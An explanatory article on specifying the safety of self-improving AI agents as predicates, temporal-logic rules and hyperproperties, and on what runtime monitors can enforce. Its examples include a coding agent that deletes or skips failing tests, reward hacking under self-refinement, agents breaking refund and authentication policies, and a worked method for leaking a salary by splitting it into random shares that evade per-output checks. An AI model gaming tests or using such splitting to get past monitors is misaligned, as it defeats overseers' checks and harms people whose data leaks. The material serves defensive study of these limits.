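# Stating the safety of self-improving AI as logical predicates on every output

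## What does it mean to state safety as predicates on every output?

A self-improving AI system changes its own answers, instructions, code or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) to perform better. Each round of changes produces a new version, and later versions may behave in ways that nobody saw when testing the first. One proposal for keeping such a system safe is to write each safety requirement as a predicate, a statement about an output that is either true or false, and to require that it be true of every output from every version. An output is anything the system delivers, such as an answer, a file or a command to another program. The full set of predicates is the system's specification.

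*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for monitoring models that revise their own work, states safety requirements in just this form. The form is much older and comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

Many of these systems are coding agents, which combine a large language model (LLM) with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as the model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and holds the weights fixed while the scaffold changes. An agent does not improve itself just by repairing a bug. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps something from the experience, reuses it, and does better as a result.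 The paper writes the agent at round t as Aₜ. An update mechanism proposes a candidate, which becomes Aₜ₊₁ if it is accepted; otherwise Aₜ stays in place. A checker is a procedure that decides, or tries to decide, whether a predicate holds. A gate is a checker that accepts or rejects a change before it takes effect.

### A coding agent with three predicates

Imagine a coding agent that repairs Python projects and also edits the instruction file that it reads before each task. Its input is a project together with a request. Its output is a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The specification has three predicates:

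- **Parsing.** After the patch, Python's own parser accepts every Python file in the project as grammatical.
- **Imports.** Every import statement in the project names a module, a package of ready-made code, on an approved list.
- **Tests.** Every test that the project contained before the patch is still there afterwards.

Suppose the project has a function that counts the days between two dates and wrongly gives every year 365 days, so that a test called `test_leap_year` fails. Version 0 of the agent replaces the function with this:

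```python
from datetime import date

def days_between(a: date, b: date) -> int:
    return (b - a).days
```

The file parses, `datetime` is on the approved list, and `test_leap_year` is still in place, so the output passes. Over the following weeks, the agent adds a line to its instructions saying that failing tests are usually out of date and should be deleted. Version 7 receives the same project and deletes `test_leap_year` instead of fixing the faulty function. Every remaining test now succeeds. The patch parses and imports nothing new, but the output fails because the test predicate is false and every predicate must be true.

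Deleting tests is a known failure of coding agents, though it does not seem to be common. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for building agents with proven properties, lists it among the reasons coding agents need formal constraints. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes written by coding agents and found that 3 of the 472 fixes that touched test files removed tests. Far more (44%) modified existing test cases, which the test predicate permits.

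The three predicates apply to patches, not to the instruction file, so the bad instruction was added without being checked, and only a patch it affected failed. A designer could also treat edits to the instructions as outputs and write predicates for them. That would require working out which instructions are bad, which is harder than noticing that a test is missing.

### The requirement as a formula

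Banerjee and colleagues write the requirement on a single agent as a contract: a precondition Φ on the input, paired with a postcondition Ψ that the output must then satisfy. Adding a subscript for the version gives the general form for a self-improving system:

> ∀t ∀x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, fₜ(x))

The formula means that for every version t and every input x, if x satisfies the precondition Φ, then x and version t's output on x together satisfy the postcondition Ψ. In the example, Ψ is the three predicates joined by "and". It takes the input as well as the output because the test predicate compares the project before and after the patch. Φ might be that every file in the project parses on arrival. If a project arrives with a file that doesn't parse because it is in an obsolete dialect of Python, Φ is false, the formula holds trivially, and the agent may do anything to that project without breaking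 its contract. A narrow precondition therefore makes a contract easier to keep but less useful. Because a language model can answer the same input differently, fₜ(x) has to stand for any output that version t might give on x, not just the one it gave in a trial.

The formula has two "for every" clauses, and they are difficult for different reasons. Tests alone cannot establish the clause over inputs, because they only cover a sample. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent tuned to score well on a fixed set of examples has no guarantee outside that set. The clause over versions covers systems that do not exist yet, and whoever writes the specification at version 0 cannot inspect the prompts or weights of version 7. The requirement can still be written down because Ψ refers only to the input and the output, so a checker written on the first day can judge a patch from version 7.

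That separation goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. (Hoare credited the approach to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts.) Hoare listed as one advantage that a programmer changing a large program may always replace a subroutine with another that "satisfies the same criterion of correctness". A self-improving system keeps replacing its own parts, so the proposal relies on this property. Hoare also warned that the notation covers only programs that finish. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and when y is zero it runs forever without violating its postcondition. In the same way, an agent that never answers violates no predicate on its outputs.

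Hoare derived the postcondition R from the text of the program. Nobody can derive a large language model's behaviour from its code in that way, so Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a call to a model "never holds by construction" and holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They attach a contract to each place where a program calls a model, while *Soteria* (2026) attaches one to each tool that an agent can use. Requirements on a whole sequence of actions, which theorists divide into safety and liveness properties, need more than a contract on a single step.

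### Writing, checking and enforcing

Adding a safety rule to an AI system involves three separate jobs that people often conflate: writing the predicate, checking it, and acting when it is false. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls these specification, verification and enforcement. Any one of them can fail even when the other two are done well.

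Suppose version 8 of the coding agent keeps `test_leap_year` but adds a marker that makes the test runner skip it. Every test is still there, so the test predicate is true and even a flawless checker passes the patch. The mistake is in how the predicate was written. *TDFlow* (2025) lists skipping tests as one way to tamper with them, along with altering test data, changing runner settings and writing code that behaves differently only under test. A better predicate would require every test that ran before the patch to still run after it, but it would still allow altered test data.

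A check prevents nothing if the checker finds the test predicate false and logs a warning, but the patch goes in anyway. *VReAct* (2026) therefore reserves the word "verification" for checks that meet certain conditions, among them that a component other than the one that produced the output gives the verdict, and that the controlling program enforces it instead of passing it back as advice. According to the paper, such a check settles a predicate for one output of one run, not for all possible runs. Meeting the two "for every" clauses this way therefore requires running the check every time, on every version, with no way to bypass it.

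Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. A line in the agent's prompt asking it not to delete tests is "prompt-only", and it fails whenever the model errs or someone slips a contrary instruction into its input. A program that compares the list of tests before and after the agent runs is "code-checked", and it fails only if the comparison has a bug. The constraint is "capability-bound" if the agent has no way to change the test folder, and so cannot delete the tests.

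They then examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. Of the constraints attached to the prompt, 67% were only requests. At 82% of the call sites, some check ran both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the sites satisfied the whole contract that their function required, and 63% of the expected constraints went unmet. One agent, Codewhale, ran a model's reply as Python after checking that it contained code, but never checked whether anyone had approved running it. The 63% figure depends on what one thinks a call site should guarantee. AI agents derived the expected contracts from descriptions of each function and human reviewers checked them, so a developer could fairly dispute individual items. The follow-up is harder to dispute, because the researchers triggered 38 of the 60 mechanisms behind the security-threatening gaps in running software, and enforcing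 the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never passes anything that violates the predicate, and complete if it passes everything that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every patch is sound and one that passes every patch is complete.

A crude checker for the import predicate shows both kinds of error. It scans each file for lines that begin with `import` and looks up the next word on the approved list. Given the line `import json, socket`, it finds `json` on the list and passes the patch even though `socket` is not approved, which is a failure of soundness. Given a line of documentation that happens to begin "import socket", it rejects a patch that imports nothing improper, which is a failure of completeness. For a safety requirement, the first error is usually worse because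 the second only discards good work, but people will soon turn off a checker that discards most good work.

Both errors disappear if the checker uses Python's parser to find the real import statements and looks up every module they name. For this predicate, that checker is sound and complete. Banerjee and colleagues also get a sound and complete checker for the contracts they place on model calls, because they allow only tests that a computer can carry out, joined by "and", "or" and "not", with no "for every" statements. The checker evaluates each test and combines the answers, so its result is correct provided the tests themselves are correct.

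The check is exact only for the predicate as written. Python code can also load a module through an ordinary function call, `__import__("socket")`, which is not an import statement, so it can gain network access without violating the predicate. The designer could instead require that the code never load an unapproved module when it runs, but that predicate is much harder to check. This trade-off is general. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the requirement's intended meaning and leaving the agent useful.

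### Predicates, rewards and scores

Developers usually steer a learning system with a reward function, which gives each output a single number, so a gain in one respect can offset a loss in another. For example, the coding agent's reward might be the share of tests that pass, minus 0.03 for each deleted test. In a project with 20 tests, one of them failing, an agent that cannot find the bug scores 0.95 by leaving the project alone and 0.97 by deleting the failing test. Raising the penalty to 0.1 reverses that ranking, but in a project with two tests, one failing, the agent still scores 0.9 by deleting the failing test and only 0.5 by leaving it alone. The test predicate rejects any patch that deletes a test, whatever else the patch achieves, so there is no penalty to set.

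Banerjee and colleagues' system looks for the agent with the highest average reward on a set of training examples, but only among agents that satisfy the contract on all valid inputs. In one of their tasks, the agent adds annotations to a program so that an automatic verifier can prove the program correct, and the contract forbids any change to the program itself. They explain that adding this rule to the reward as a penalty would not be enough, because the penalty would act only on the training examples, while the rule has to hold for every program a user might submit.

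The reward is still needed, because an output can satisfy every predicate without being useful. An empty patch repairs nothing, but it passes all three of the coding agent's predicates if the project already met the parsing and import conditions. Anthropic makes a similar division in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. A short list of hard constraints acts as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions", while Claude weighs most other considerations against each other. Refusing is always compatible with the hard constraints, but Anthropic adds that refusing too readily has serious downsides. Unlike with predicates, the model itself judges whether an action falls under these constraints, and Anthropic means them to govern only flagrant cases.

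A classifier is a model trained to estimate, for example, how likely a patch is to be malicious. Setting a threshold on its score produces a predicate, such as "the score is below 0.2", which a program can check without error. But a patch can satisfy this predicate and still be malicious, so the classifier's error rates matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the rate to look at is how often the verifier (here, the classifier) accepts wrong outputs. Overall accuracy can hide this rate. If 20 patches in 1,000 are malicious, a classifier that accepts everything is 98% accurate but accepts all 20 malicious patches.

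For some requirements, an estimate of this sort is the best method available. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) notes that a few lines of code can check whether logs were kept for twenty-four months, but no amount of code can determine whether a disclosure was "adequate". Similarly, a program can check that a project still contains every test, but it can't check that a patch does no harm, at least until somebody supplies a definition of harm that a program can apply.

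## What happened when a self-revising model was held to such predicates?

Sahoo and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave it 189 tasks from three public benchmarks: HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python functions; GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems; and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The model answered each task, received an assessment of its answer and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. The paper calls its predicates constraints.

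The self-improvement in this trial was modest. After each cycle, SAHOO turns the assessment into a new prompt, and the same model with that prompt counts as the next version, so the weights never change. The trial therefore covers only a system that revises its own answers. A system that rewrites its code or retrains itself has more ways to escape a constraint. SAHOO also scores quality against a reference solution and uses that score to write the next prompt, but a deployed system would usually have no reference solution.

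### Four kinds of constraint

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Format | The answer is valid Python; it includes step-by-step reasoning; it stays within a length limit |
| Content | No personal information; no instructions for harmful activities |
| Logical | The answer is consistent with itself; its conclusions follow from its premises |
| Ethical | No discriminatory content; no deceptive reasoning |

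Ordinary programs check the format constraints and the simpler content constraints. Learned evaluators, which are models that judge text, check any constraint that depends on meaning. A single row of the table can require both. For example, a program can spot a phone number by its pattern, but deciding whether a paragraph amounts to instructions for something harmful takes judgement.

Learned evaluators make mistakes even on easy questions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models as judges of whether an answer followed a constraint, after removing subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response." The judges still got 5–8% of verdicts wrong. Most of the errors were false alarms. The judges rejected 9–15% of compliant answers but passed fewer than 2% of noncompliant ones. The test covered only constraints on style, wording, format and number, so it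 does not show whether the pattern carries over to a constraint like "no deceptive reasoning."

### An average in place of "every"

SAHOO sums up the verdicts on an output y in a constraint preservation score:

> CPS(y) = (1/K) × Σₖ 1[Cₖ(y) = true]

K is the number of constraints, and the bracketed term is 1 if y satisfies constraint Cₖ and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this a "hard metric". Each verdict is all-or-nothing, but the score is an average. An answer that breaks one of four constraints scores 0.75, whether the broken constraint forbids deceptive reasoning or requires step-by-step working.

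A score that matched the specification would multiply the verdicts instead of averaging them, so a single failure would make the score zero. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, computed both measures for 15 models on constraints that fixed programs could check, such as writing an essay without a given letter. With eight constraints at once, the models satisfied a given constraint about 41% of the time, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying every constraint is roughly the product of the chances of satisfying each one. On that assumption, a model that kept each of eight constraints 95% of the time would keep all eight only 66% of the time. SAHOO's constraints are mostly easier than Vasileva's, which were deliberately awkward, but an average would hide joint failures there too.

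The stopping rule is even weaker. SAHOO halts immediately if a cycle scores zero. The paper describes a zero score as several critical constraints failing together, but under its formula the score is zero only if every constraint fails. An answer that reveals personal information, contradicts itself and deceives the reader, but is valid Python, scores 0.25 on those four constraints, so the cycles continue. Elsewhere the paper sets a stricter aim, that the score should stay at or near one and any violation counts as a breach, but the stopping rule does not enforce it.

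Two other monitors, neither of which uses the constraints, can interrupt the process. The Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's original behaviour in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical distribution, then adds up the four differences using learned weights. Its alarm threshold was calibrated on 18 tasks, and it does not measure whether the original behaviour was acceptable. SAHOO also estimates the risk that quality will fall below its earlier best. If that risk exceeds a set level, it issues a warning and suggests a pause.

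### Correction by prompt

If an answer breaks a constraint without triggering a halt, SAHOO lists the violation in the next prompt with an instruction to fix it. The prompt emphasizes ethical violations more than format violations, and the emphasis grows with the number of violations. In the ranking by Weng and colleagues, this is a check in code followed by "prompt-only" enforcement. Guaranteeing compliance requires a different mechanism.

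Asking a model to revise its answers helps less than one might expect. When Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their answers, the share that satisfied every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for one model, 3.7 for another and not at all for the third. This may be partly because the faulty draft stays in the model's context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is especially prone to this problem, became gradually less accurate as it refined its own answers, whereas taking a majority vote among fresh attempts made it more accurate.

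Constraints can also conflict. Eshghie (2025), in *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime*, describes loops in which a model satisfies one constraint by breaking another, then reverses the change when told about the new violation. Eshghie's remedy is a second model that reads the whole history of attempts and proposes a compromise. That makes sense for style preferences, but a compromise between two safety predicates would leave at least one of them false. Sahoo and colleagues saw a similar tension in the truthfulness tasks, where more fluent answers tended to be less factual.

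### The results, and the split between domains

| Domain | Gain in quality | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 18.3% | 0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3.8% | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications, and even one fabrication breaks the specification. The paper describes violations in this domain as low, which may be fair given how many answers the model produced over so many cycles.

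The clean record in code and mathematics does not show that SAHOO can correct violations. If no answer violated a constraint, SAHOO never had a violation to list in a prompt, so the quality gains in those two domains must have come from the rest of the feedback. The corrective mechanism was used only in the truthfulness tasks, and the total of 170 violations there does not show how many were later corrected.

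Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their framework works well for tasks with clear specifications and less well for open-ended ones. The results fit that conclusion, since the scores were perfect on constraints that can be checked mechanically and the failures came on constraints that need judgement. The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. Models see a great deal of Python in training and rarely need supervision to write code that parses, while TruthfulQA consists of questions that models are prone to get wrong. Some of the 170 violations could also be false alarms of the kind that Canaverde and colleagues measured. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to test mechanical constraints that are hard to satisfy, or give the coding tasks constraints that need judgement.

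The evaluator's judgement may also become less reliable over repeated cycles. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one model revise essays using feedback and scores from another, and found that the scores could diverge from the ratings of human readers who had the same criteria. A model that keeps revising to satisfy an evaluator may learn what the evaluator scores highly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that checks such as truthfulness often need human evaluation, which limits how far the method can scale.

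Mechanical checks have a different weakness. A perfect score covers only what the check can detect. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had models revise 24 short programs over ten rounds. In one version of the experiment, a gate rejected any revision in which a static analyser, a tool that scans code for known kinds of vulnerability, found a new problem. By the analyser's count of serious flaws, no program got worse. But when another model reviewed the finished code, it found more hidden security flaws than at the start in 20.8% of the runs, compared with 12.5% without a gate. In one case, the user had asked for simpler code, and the model deleted the function that validated user input, a change the analyser had no rule against.

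Chen and colleagues suspect that a passing scan leads models to make bolder changes. The evidence that the gate made matters worse is thin, because the experiment used so few programs and a model did the review, but the evidence that it missed the hidden flaws is much stronger. The same experiment also provides some of the best support for explicit predicates. Chen and colleagues' full system identifies the functions and patterns that protect a program, such as input validation and permission checks, and rejects revisions that remove them. Combined with tests, the analyser and a limit on the size of each change, this cut the share of runs with more hidden flaws to 2.1%. How well such predicates work therefore depends largely on whether someone has specified the property that a revision might destroy.

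### The missing comparison

Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same loop without safeguards. They write that such a loop "would likely exhibit substantially higher drift", but without the comparison nobody can tell how much of the good behaviour came from the safeguards.

Some of the levelling-off in SAHOO's drift index would probably have happened without its safeguards. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times each, with no safeguard except an instruction to preserve the content. With the randomness in the model's output set to zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average and the last about 0.03%. A judge model checked ten of the abstracts and found that all had kept their meaning. Since repeated revision can settle down by itself, an early levelling-off in the index is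 weak evidence that SAHOO's safeguards work.

Without safeguards, repeated revision can make code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs and had GPT-4o revise each one over ten rounds without human intervention. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and even requests to make the code more secure led to 38. HumanEval is a poor test for this kind of decline because its short functions have few security protections to lose. SAHOO's zero violations in code therefore do not show that it would have prevented the decline that Shukla and colleagues saw.

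The choice of model matters too. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts with no predicates to satisfy. The models declared that they had converged in 31 of 54 runs, but the rate ranged from every run for two Claude models to one run in nine for GPT-4o. A trial on Qwen3-8B alone is therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave in the same loop. Even for Qwen3-8B, the convergence rate is unclear, because Sahoo and colleagues give it as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cautiously cites SAHOO as evidence that alignment-related outcomes can shift over a limited series of updates.

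The trial reveals least about ethical constraints, because programming exercises, school arithmetic and factual questions give a model few occasions to discriminate against anyone. A low count of ethical violations would therefore mean little. Sahoo and colleagues concede that explicit constraints are "hard to write for many ethical or value laden properties". They consider SAHOO most valuable for safety-critical applications whose constraints people can specify formally, and less useful where people cannot do so. They also warn that human oversight, on which the framework relies, may fail against a highly capable or deceptive system.

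## Which safety requirements can be checked on a single output?

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the limits of their method to values that people cannot specify formally. But a requirement can be perfectly precise and still be impossible to judge from one output, because the evidence for a violation lies somewhere else. Imagine an agent that handles email for a company. It reads incoming messages, opens customer records and other files, issues refunds and sends replies. Its owner sets eight rules:

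| Rule | Requirement | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | No email contains a full payment card number. | The email |
| Refunds | Every refund goes to the payment method that paid for the order. | The refund command and the order database |
| Authentication | The agent opens a customer's record only after that customer has proved their identity. | The run so far |
| Replies | Every customer who writes eventually gets a reply. | The whole run, however long it lasts |
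| Deadline | Every customer who writes gets a reply within 24 hours. | The run so far and a clock |
| Salaries | Emails to outsiders reveal nothing about staff salaries. | Several runs to compare |
| Spam | The agent wrongly discards Spanish emails at the same rate as English ones. | Many emails, with the correct decision for each |
| Losses | No email causes its recipient to lose money. | Events after the email arrives |

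Only the card-number and refund rules are predicates on a single output. For card numbers, a few lines of code can search each email for a number with the right length and check digit.

Checking the refund rule requires a fact that the output does not contain. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar policy, under which a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, tried to issue it even though its prompt contained the policy. The paper's system, Agent-C, prevents this by looking up how the customer paid and comparing that with the refund command. The check does not depend on what the agent did earlier, so it still concerns a single output.

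### Safety and liveness

The authentication rule does depend on what the agent did earlier, because a command to open Ana's record looks the same whether or not Ana has proved her identity. The rule is therefore a predicate on a trace, which is the whole sequence of the system's outputs or actions over time. In this example, the trace also includes what customers do.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided requirements for programs that run several processes at once into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one example, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out, and the safety property is that they never add a message to a full buffer or take one from an empty buffer. Hoare's P{Q}R notation also expresses a safety property. It doesn't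 require the program to finish, which is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the definitions exact. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy a requirement. P is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing afterwards can repair it:

> ∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P

Here σ is any infinite trace, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and σ[..i]β is those steps followed by an infinite continuation β. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever. If the agent opens Ana's record at step 4 and Ana did not prove her identity in steps 1 to 3, the trace violates the authentication rule whatever happens from step 5 onwards.

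P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation that satisfies the requirement:

> ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

The reply rule fits this definition. An agent that has ignored Ana for a year could still answer tomorrow, so no one can prove a violation from a log, however long it is. Adding a 24-hour deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a later reply can't undo a missed deadline. Designers can often make a liveness property checkable in this way, but the new rule is stricter. For example, a reply after 25 hours breaks the new rule even though it satisfies the original one.

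Some requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the agent may send a customer only acknowledgement emails until a human takes over, and a human must eventually take over. The ban on other emails before the handover is a safety property, and the requirement that the handover happen is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

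Their proof shows how to split any property P into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part contains every trace that never reaches a point from which P is unattainable. The liveness part contains every trace that does reach such a point, plus every trace in P. Only the traces in P belong to both. The second set is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in it, either one in P or, if P is already unattainable, any continuation at all.

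Splitting a requirement into a safety property and a liveness property is useful because the two need different kinds of proof. Proving a safety property means showing that the system starts in an acceptable state and that every step keeps it in one. A checker can enforce the second condition by refusing any step that would violate it. Proving a liveness property means showing that the system keeps getting closer to the required event, and a checker cannot create that progress by refusing steps.

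People who work on AI safety use "safety" more broadly, to mean roughly avoiding harm. A rule that the agent must eventually pass every report of a gas leak to a human is a liveness property, though most people would call it a safety requirement. A ban on green text is a safety property in the technical sense, whether or not green text is harmful. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" for any requirement on an agent's plan that temporal logic can express, including liveness properties.

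### "No access before authentication" in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. For a customer c, the authentication rule is:

> G (access(c) → O auth(c))

- **access(c)** is true at a step in which the agent opens c's record.
- **auth(c)** is true at a step in which c proves their identity.
- **→** means "if … then".
- **O**, for "once", means that what follows is true now or was true at some earlier step.
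- **G**, for "globally", means that what follows is true at every step.

The formula for c is true if, whenever the agent opens c's record, c has already proved their identity. In the trace auth(Ana), access(Ana), access(Ben), the formula for Ana is true, but the formula for Ben is false because the agent opens Ben's record at the third step and no earlier step contains auth(Ben).

The reply rule has almost the same form:

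> G (message(c) → F reply(c))

F, for "finally", means that what follows is true now or will be at a later step. A checker can evaluate O from a record of the past, but F depends on events that may not have happened yet. The checker can still evaluate F if it has a complete plan before the agent starts. Dantas and colleagues assume that plans are finite, so a checker can read a plan to the end and see whether it includes the reply, but an email service that runs indefinitely has no such plan.

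The formula leaves open what counts as authentication. In one of Kamath and colleagues' specifications, the agent may fetch an order only if it has already looked up a user by email address. The lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the order must belong to that user. Without the condition on ownership, customers could identify themselves truthfully and then read a stranger's order. (Knowing an email address is weak proof of identity, but that is a fault in the policy, not in the check.)

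Agents do break rules of this kind. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a model that judges outputs against written policies, fetched the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for policy compliance across the paper's customer-service tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83.7%. Agent-C raised both to 100% by checking each command against the trace before the command ran.

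### Harm split across several outputs

An agent can also do harm through outputs that are each acceptable on their own. Dantas and colleagues warn of effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". They found that monitoring agents as they run provides guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

An agent can easily defeat the card-number rule by sending a sixteen-digit number in four emails of four digits each. No email contains a full card number, so all four pass. A checker with memory can join the digits that each recipient has received and test the result, but it would still miss four parts sent to four people who then combine them. Joining the digits from all outgoing mail would catch that too, but it would also produce many false alarms.

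A better split leaves nothing suspicious in either part. Suppose someone has tricked the agent into leaking a salary of 52,000. The agent picks a random six-digit number, 731,406, and sends it in one email, then sends 320,594 in another. The two numbers add up to 1,052,000, whose last six digits are the salary. Each number alone is random and carries no information about the salary, so no predicate on a single email could distinguish it from a harmless reference number.

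Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, consider a secret split into k shares that a system might output in different runs. A checker that starts afresh with each run would miss the leak, because the evidence may be spread over as many as k runs. The checker therefore has to keep its memory between runs and, for a self-improving system, between versions of the system.

A blunter rule doesn't require the checker to recognize the secret. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a two-state checker for a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. It allows every action until a file is read, then switches to a state in which it rejects any attempt to send. Applied to the salary file, this checker would stop the split salary and every other encoding of it, if the agent learned the salary from the file in that run. It would also stop every harmless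 email for the rest of the run. And it works only if the designer has listed every way to send a message, which Schneider warns can be hard. A calendar invitation, for example, can carry text to an outsider.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's checker is a monitor, a program that follows another program's steps and halts it when the next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has access to only one run, so it cannot enforce a policy that depends on other runs. It has no information about the future, so it cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

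A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. If it halts the email agent just before the 24-hour deadline, the clock keeps running and the customer gets no reply. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit measured in the program's own steps, since a halted program takes no more of them. Even then, the customer may not get a reply. If the agent must reply within 50 steps and the monitor halts it after 49, the agent has kept the rule but will never reply. A monitor also needs a procedure that decides whether a given finite run is acceptable, and for some predicates no such procedure exists.

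Schneider points out that monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a designer can give each enforceable predicate its own monitor and add more later.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can edit a run as well as end it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can drop a program's actions or insert new ones. It requires a monitor to stop bad runs and preserve the meaning of good ones. Without the second condition, a monitor could enforce almost any policy by discarding all the agent's actions and sending a fixed, harmless message instead.

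In a later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers proved that editing monitors can enforce some liveness properties as well as all the safety properties that halting monitors can enforce. The monitor holds actions back, signals success to the program, and carries the actions out once the run satisfies the policy. Suppose the email agent must eventually write an audit record in any run where it deletes messages. The monitor can hold the deletions until the agent writes the record. If the agent never writes it, the messages remain in the mailbox.

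This technique does not work for the reply rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that it fails for a similar rule, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program with two or more resources can close each one in turn and still have something open at every moment, so the monitor can never safely release the actions. Similarly, a busy inbox may always contain an unanswered message, even if the agent eventually answers every message.

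A monitor also cannot hold back an email that is part of a conversation. Ligatti and colleagues observe that it cannot pretend to send the email, wait for the response, see what the program does with it, and then undo the sending. The 2003 paper considers monitors that must let each acceptable action through before the program takes the next one. If the program might attempt any sequence of actions, as a language model might, these monitors can enforce only safety properties, even if they can edit its actions.

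### Confidentiality compares two runs

The salary rule is not a trace property. Suppose the agent sends an email proposing a meeting at three o'clock if the director earns more than 100,000, and at four o'clock otherwise. An outsider who knows this can tell from the meeting time whether the director earns more than 100,000. Nothing in the email or the rest of the run is objectionable on its own. The leak is the difference between this email and the one the agent would have written if the salary had been on the other side of that threshold.

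Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A trace property divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system satisfies it if all of its possible runs are acceptable. A hyperproperty instead divides systems into acceptable and unacceptable ones, treating each system as the set of all its possible runs. One of their examples is observational determinism:

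> ∀t, t′ ∈ T: t[0] =ₗ t′[0] ⇒ t ≈ₗ t′

T is the set of the system's possible runs, t and t′ are any two of them, and t[0] is the state in which t starts. The subscript l, for "low clearance", restricts each comparison to what an outsider can observe. The formula means that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout. If the starting state includes the messages outsiders will send, two runs that differ only in the director's salary must produce the same emails to outsiders.

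Standard temporal logic cannot express requirements that compare several runs, because its formulas describe one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended it with quantifiers over several runs at once.

Two finite runs are enough to expose a violation of observational determinism, so a developer can test for one by running two copies of the agent, one with the real salary file and one with invented salaries, and comparing their emails to outsiders. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if k runs are always enough to expose a violation of a requirement, the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running together. However, a match between two copies rules out a violation only for that pair of salary files. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the test has to give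 both copies the same random choices.

An apparently harmless change to a system can also break confidentiality. If every possible run of version 8 was already possible in version 7, then version 8 inherits every trace property of version 7, because removing possible runs cannot add a bad one. Hyperproperties do not always carry over. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are therefore 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit adds no new runs, but it reveals the secret every time.

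### Averages and outcomes

No single decision can break the spam rule. Suppose the agent wrongly discards 40 of 1,000 legitimate emails in Spanish and 20 of 1,000 in English. The error rates are 4% and 2%, so the agent breaks the rule, but none of the 60 mistakes breaks it on its own. To detect a violation, a checker needs many decisions and the correct answer for each, which usually has to come from a person.

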